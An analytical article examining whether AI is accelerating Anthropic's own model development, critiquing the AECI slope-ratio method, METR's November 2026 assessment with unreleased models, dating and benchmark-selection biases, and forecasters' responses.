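#### Opus 5 and a change in the rule

Opus 5 has the highest AECI of any model in these cards, but Anthropic plotted it as a non-frontier model and left the ratios unchanged. Under the rule stated in April, a model that scores higher than every earlier one should be included in the fit. Anthropic called Opus 5 "nominally the highest" but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5, which scored 161.3.

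If that was the reason, Anthropic didn't apply it consistently. The interval for Mythos 5 also overlaps most of the interval for Mythos Preview, yet Mythos 5 counted as a new record. Anthropic may have relied on its wider judgement of the models. In its biology tests, for example, it found Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview at open-ended work, although it rated the two as comparable in AI research.

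The exclusion makes a difference. These are the ratios for different lists of models after the break at Opus 4.6, calculated with the formula above and the old line held at 13.6 points a year:

| Models after the break | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | 2.5 |
| Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 | 2.1 |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Only Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | 1.7 |

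Each added model lowers the ratio, so leaving out Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 made Anthropic's progress look faster. The omission errs on the side of caution for a warning system, and it doesn't help the company's argument that no dangerous acceleration took place.

The table still treats the jump as a change of slope. If the second line doesn't have to start where the first ends, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 give a ratio of 1.0, and adding Opus 5 lowers it to 0.8. The same three scores give a ratio of 2.1 if the lines have to meet.

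Opus 5 complicates the explanation that only the larger tier jumped. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old trend and that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. The smaller tier may have caught up three months later, perhaps by using the same research advances. Anthropic sees no further change in slope, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as advancing the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. According to its summary, the model speeds up Anthropic's own AI research in line with current trends. The card still tracks the AECI but also includes other internal measures of how much AI accelerates research.

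### Anthropic's tests of stability

Anthropic tested the April result in two ways. It recalculated the ratio after removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. It also re-estimated the index as of each earlier release date, using only data available at that time. This second test addresses the right problem, because the break at Mythos Preview would mean little if every new model looked like a break when it first appeared. The card gives no figures for either test.

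Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its largest source of uncertainty. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks it used were also too easy for the model, so only a few results determined its exact score.

The error bars are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic re-estimated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the results. Any two such samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with fresh sets. For a simple average, this method gives an interval only about half as wide as the usual one:

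width compared with the usual interval = √((1 − 0.8) / 0.8) = 0.5

If the same holds for the AECI, the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval drops to about 153.5 points, and the ratio at the Opus 4.6 break drops to 1.2. Benchmarks that favour all of Anthropic's recent models would also raise Opus 4.6's score, so the ratio is somewhat less uncertain than this suggests.

*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* shows how much a change of benchmarks can affect predicted time horizons. The paper, by a statistician who works on Epoch's index, bases its predictions on the relation between AECI scores and METR's measurements. When Anthropic switched to the smaller set of benchmarks for Opus 4.8, the predicted 50% horizon of Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8, and that of Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 to 15.4, although neither model had changed.

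### Outside estimates

Public scores suggest a smaller jump, though this evidence is weak by itself. The newsletter article reports that the writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. The article doesn't verify the conversion, and it notes that the converted score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one, though most of the others did.

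Fable 5 is a better check, because it shares its base model with Mythos 5 and has a public score. Epoch AI scores it at 162.5 points, only about half a point above the trend line through the industry's reasoning records on that date. Fable 5 is one of those records, so its score pulls the line slightly towards it, and its safeguards may have lowered that score. Still, half a point is far less than the nearly six points by which Mythos 5 exceeded Anthropic's old trend.

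Both results can be correct. Anthropic's line includes only its own models, and a single company's line can jump just because the company catches up with its rivals. Anthropic may also improve faster on its internal benchmarks than on public ones, as the newsletter article suggests.

METR tested an unreleased version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had evaluated had solved. It found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but relied partly on information from Anthropic to make that judgement. The tasks also weren't hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

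Results for Mythos Preview also depend on which version a tester used. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, while the statistician had predicted 5.5 hours from the AECI. METR had tested an early version from February or March, but the AECI score was for the version announced on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The lower figure therefore doesn't disprove the jump on the AECI, but part of that jump may have come from changes made in the weeks before the announcement.

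### What Anthropic thinks caused the bend

Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upwards, but denies that AI doubled the speed of its research. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview. They said that the weaker models available then had given no significant help. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, though it told external reviewers somewhat more. Anthropic also found that the major discoveries first credited to Mythos Preview looked smaller on closer inspection.

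The company adds that faster progress up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, so the ratio can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This limits the ratio's use as a warning, because the models that caused a speed-up have been in use for months by the time it appears in the scores.

Anthropic's last argument concerns the size of the effect. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Because research also needs computing power to test ideas, the company estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take productivity gains about ten times as large.

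The newsletter article disputes the second estimate. It cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who calculated that speeding up the work fourfold would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, already close to the threshold. The survey was an informal poll with 130 responses, and the article notes that its wording may have influenced the answers. The two estimates differ mainly on how much extra labour can make up for limited computing power, which a trend line through model scores can't show.

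## METR's November 2026 assessment with unreleased models

In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk of METR had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic gave them scores for models it hadn't released. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to about 1.4.

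### How METR built the trend

METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's released and internal models over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. According to Globaia, scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 points a year after it. METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.5 to 2.8.

These slopes are almost the same as those in Anthropic's April chart with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5. But the April estimate was based on only two later models, and after Mythos 5 in June, the company seemed to have returned to its old pace. Unless the older scores have changed, the models from July to October must have improved quickly to bring the slope back up to 29.

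METR's overall judgement is less precise than the fit. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only tasks with well-defined goals. It also draws on interviews and internal data. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of models or method. Including other companies gives a ratio of 1.4, which is below the interval's lower end. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

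### What the unreleased models change

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the unreleased models by the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The article also lists one much older model, Unreleased 2022.

Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Internal scores avoid the delay before launch, which helps when measuring how fast a laboratory is improving.

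However, including internal versions removes the delay between training and launch only for those models. If older models are plotted by launch date and the newest by the date training finished, the newest points are too far to the left and the line is too steep.

Suppose the true pace after the break is 25.5 points a year, which is 1.7 times the old pace of 15. Anthropic finishes a model every two months and launches it six weeks later, roughly the delay for Mythos Preview. The last three of the year's six models are unreleased and are dated by when they were finished, while the first three are dated by launch. The unreleased models therefore lie 2.9 points above the line through the launched ones. Refitting the second slope by least squares, with the old line held fixed, gives 28.4 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace.

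A mismatch in dates could therefore produce the whole difference between 1.7 and 1.9 without any change in pace. If only the last model has a finishing date, the ratio is 1.8. The actual effect depends on how METR dated the models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one base model. If METR gave both versions the public model's launch date, the mismatch affects fewer data points and less of the increase is artificial.

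### When other companies' models join the line

Globaia reports that METR has two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, so that part of its later speed came from catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make their 2025 scores too high and the ratio of 1.4 too low.

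A rough calculation shows how far behind Anthropic would have to have been. Suppose Anthropic had the best model in March 2024 and again in October 2026, but was g points behind the best rival in October 2025. The frontier envelope then rises faster than Anthropic's own line before the break and more slowly after it. With about 1.6 years before the break and one year after it,

ratio for all companies = (29 − g) / (15 + g/1.6)

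A gap of 4.3 points gives a ratio of 1.4. METR may have combined the models differently, but a gap of about that size would be enough to explain its result.

Public scores partly support the first explanation. On Epoch AI's September list, no Anthropic model set an overall record between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR's comparison period therefore starts when Anthropic was ahead and ends when it was behind, which makes the company's earlier slope lower than the industry's. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

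METR's time horizons suggest a smaller gap. In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the old task set trailed GPT-5's by less than a fifth of a doubling, or about one point on Epoch's index by Epoch's rough conversion. This could mean that rivals' benchmark scores were inflated. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, a strength of Claude models, so Anthropic may instead have been further behind in other fields.

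Tuning can also make 1.9 too high. If Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested, its own recent scores are inflated.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving all the companies' 2025 models private tests written after those models came out. If the rivals' lead shrank, tuning would be the better explanation, and if it stayed the same, Anthropic really was behind. Anthropic could also calculate the gap separately for the public and internal parts of the AECI, because rivals could train for the public benchmarks but not for Anthropic's internal ones.

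### A laboratory that catches up

A company's trend line can become much steeper while the industry progresses at a constant rate. In this invented example, the leading laboratory gains 18 points every year. The follower gains 15 points in each of the first two years and 29 in the third, the same slopes as in METR's fit.

| Start of | Leader | Follower | Frontier envelope | Follower's gain | Envelope's gain |
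|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 120 | 115 | 120 | – | – |
| Year 2 | 138 | 130 | 138 | 15 | 18 |
| Year 3 | 156 | 145 | 156 | 15 | 18 |
| Year 4 | 174 | 174 | 174 | 29 | 18 |

The follower's slope ratio is 1.9 and the envelope's is 1.0. The follower's 29-point improvement in the third year was real, but it may have happened only because the follower could adopt methods the leader had already found. It can't keep improving this way once it has caught up. A gain of 18 points in the following year would mean that it had been catching up, while another gain of 29 would bring it to 203 and make the envelope steeper too.

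The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public index, OpenAI's line became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry isn't moving at four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

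This argument has the advantage of not depending on Anthropic's internal benchmarks or unreleased models. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break, so the explanation works only if the company needed most of that time to scale up the training. nostalgebraist also describes the public data as sparse and noisy.

Catching up is a weaker explanation for the latest public scores. In June, Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the industry's trend line, as we would expect from a company that had just caught up, but in November Claude Fable 5.2 was well above the line. A company that only copies its rivals can't get that far ahead of them, though a single record is weak evidence.

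### A jump in scores or a change of pace

Critics use "one-time jump" in two senses. Either scores jump once, for instance because of an unusually large model, and then keep rising at the old pace, or the pace itself increases once and then stays constant.

The table shows how far Anthropic's best model should be above the company's old trend under three assumptions. The six-point jump matches Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview, and the factor of 1.63 comes from one of dprkay's fits.

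| Date in 2026 | Jump of 6 points, then the old pace | Jump of 6 points, then 1.63 times the old pace | No jump, pace rises from 15 to 29 in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (Mythos Preview) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 9 June (Mythos 5) | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 15 October | 6.0 | 10.9 | 14.5 |

In June, a jump followed by the old pace fitted Mythos 5 best, but the differences in that row are within the error of a single AECI score, about four points either way. By October, the scores expected under a pure jump and a lasting change of pace differ by more than eight points.

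The unreleased models matter most for the argument that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone could argue this from the public models alone, but thinks the argument no longer works once the internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

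dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump combined with a slope of 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the faster pace starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the factor is 1.69. Both figures are below 1.9 because a line without a jump has to count the jump as part of the slope. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress has doubled in speed only recently, and that for much of 2026 it was about 1.5 times as fast as before.

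METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this may refer only to the growth rate. One model could still have used more compute than the trend in earlier models would suggest, which would produce a jump.

According to Globaia, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman argue in the publication Scheme that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. A year of data can't easily separate a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. For example, a company that gains a constant 29 points a year is up 14.5 points after six months. A company whose pace rises steadily from 15 to 43 points a year is up 11 points after six months and 29 by the end of the year. The 3.5-point difference at six months is within the uncertainty of one score. In the second year, however,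 the first company gains another 29 points, while the second gains 57 if its pace keeps rising at the same rate.

### How forecasters and critics responded

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, changed its predictions within a week. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. All six authors now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Applying the same 80% to the ratio of 1.4 would give a speed-up of only about 1.3, so the choice of models affects this forecast too.

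In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He starts his estimates by taking METR's findings at face value.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. On the AECI alone, a slope of 29 points a year is at least twice the earlier pace only if that pace was 14.5 or less. If Anthropic's growth in 2024 and 2025 was unusually slow, the policy requires a comparison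 with a faster period, which would lower the ratio.

Other critics question how well benchmark trends reflect real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October, the length of these tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's slopes. METR has the same concern about the AECI's focus on checkable tasks, but notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

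Outsiders can't check most of the analysis because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the acceleration could help others go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The finishing dates of the older models and the AECI scores of rival models would let outsiders test the dating problem and the ratio of 1.4.
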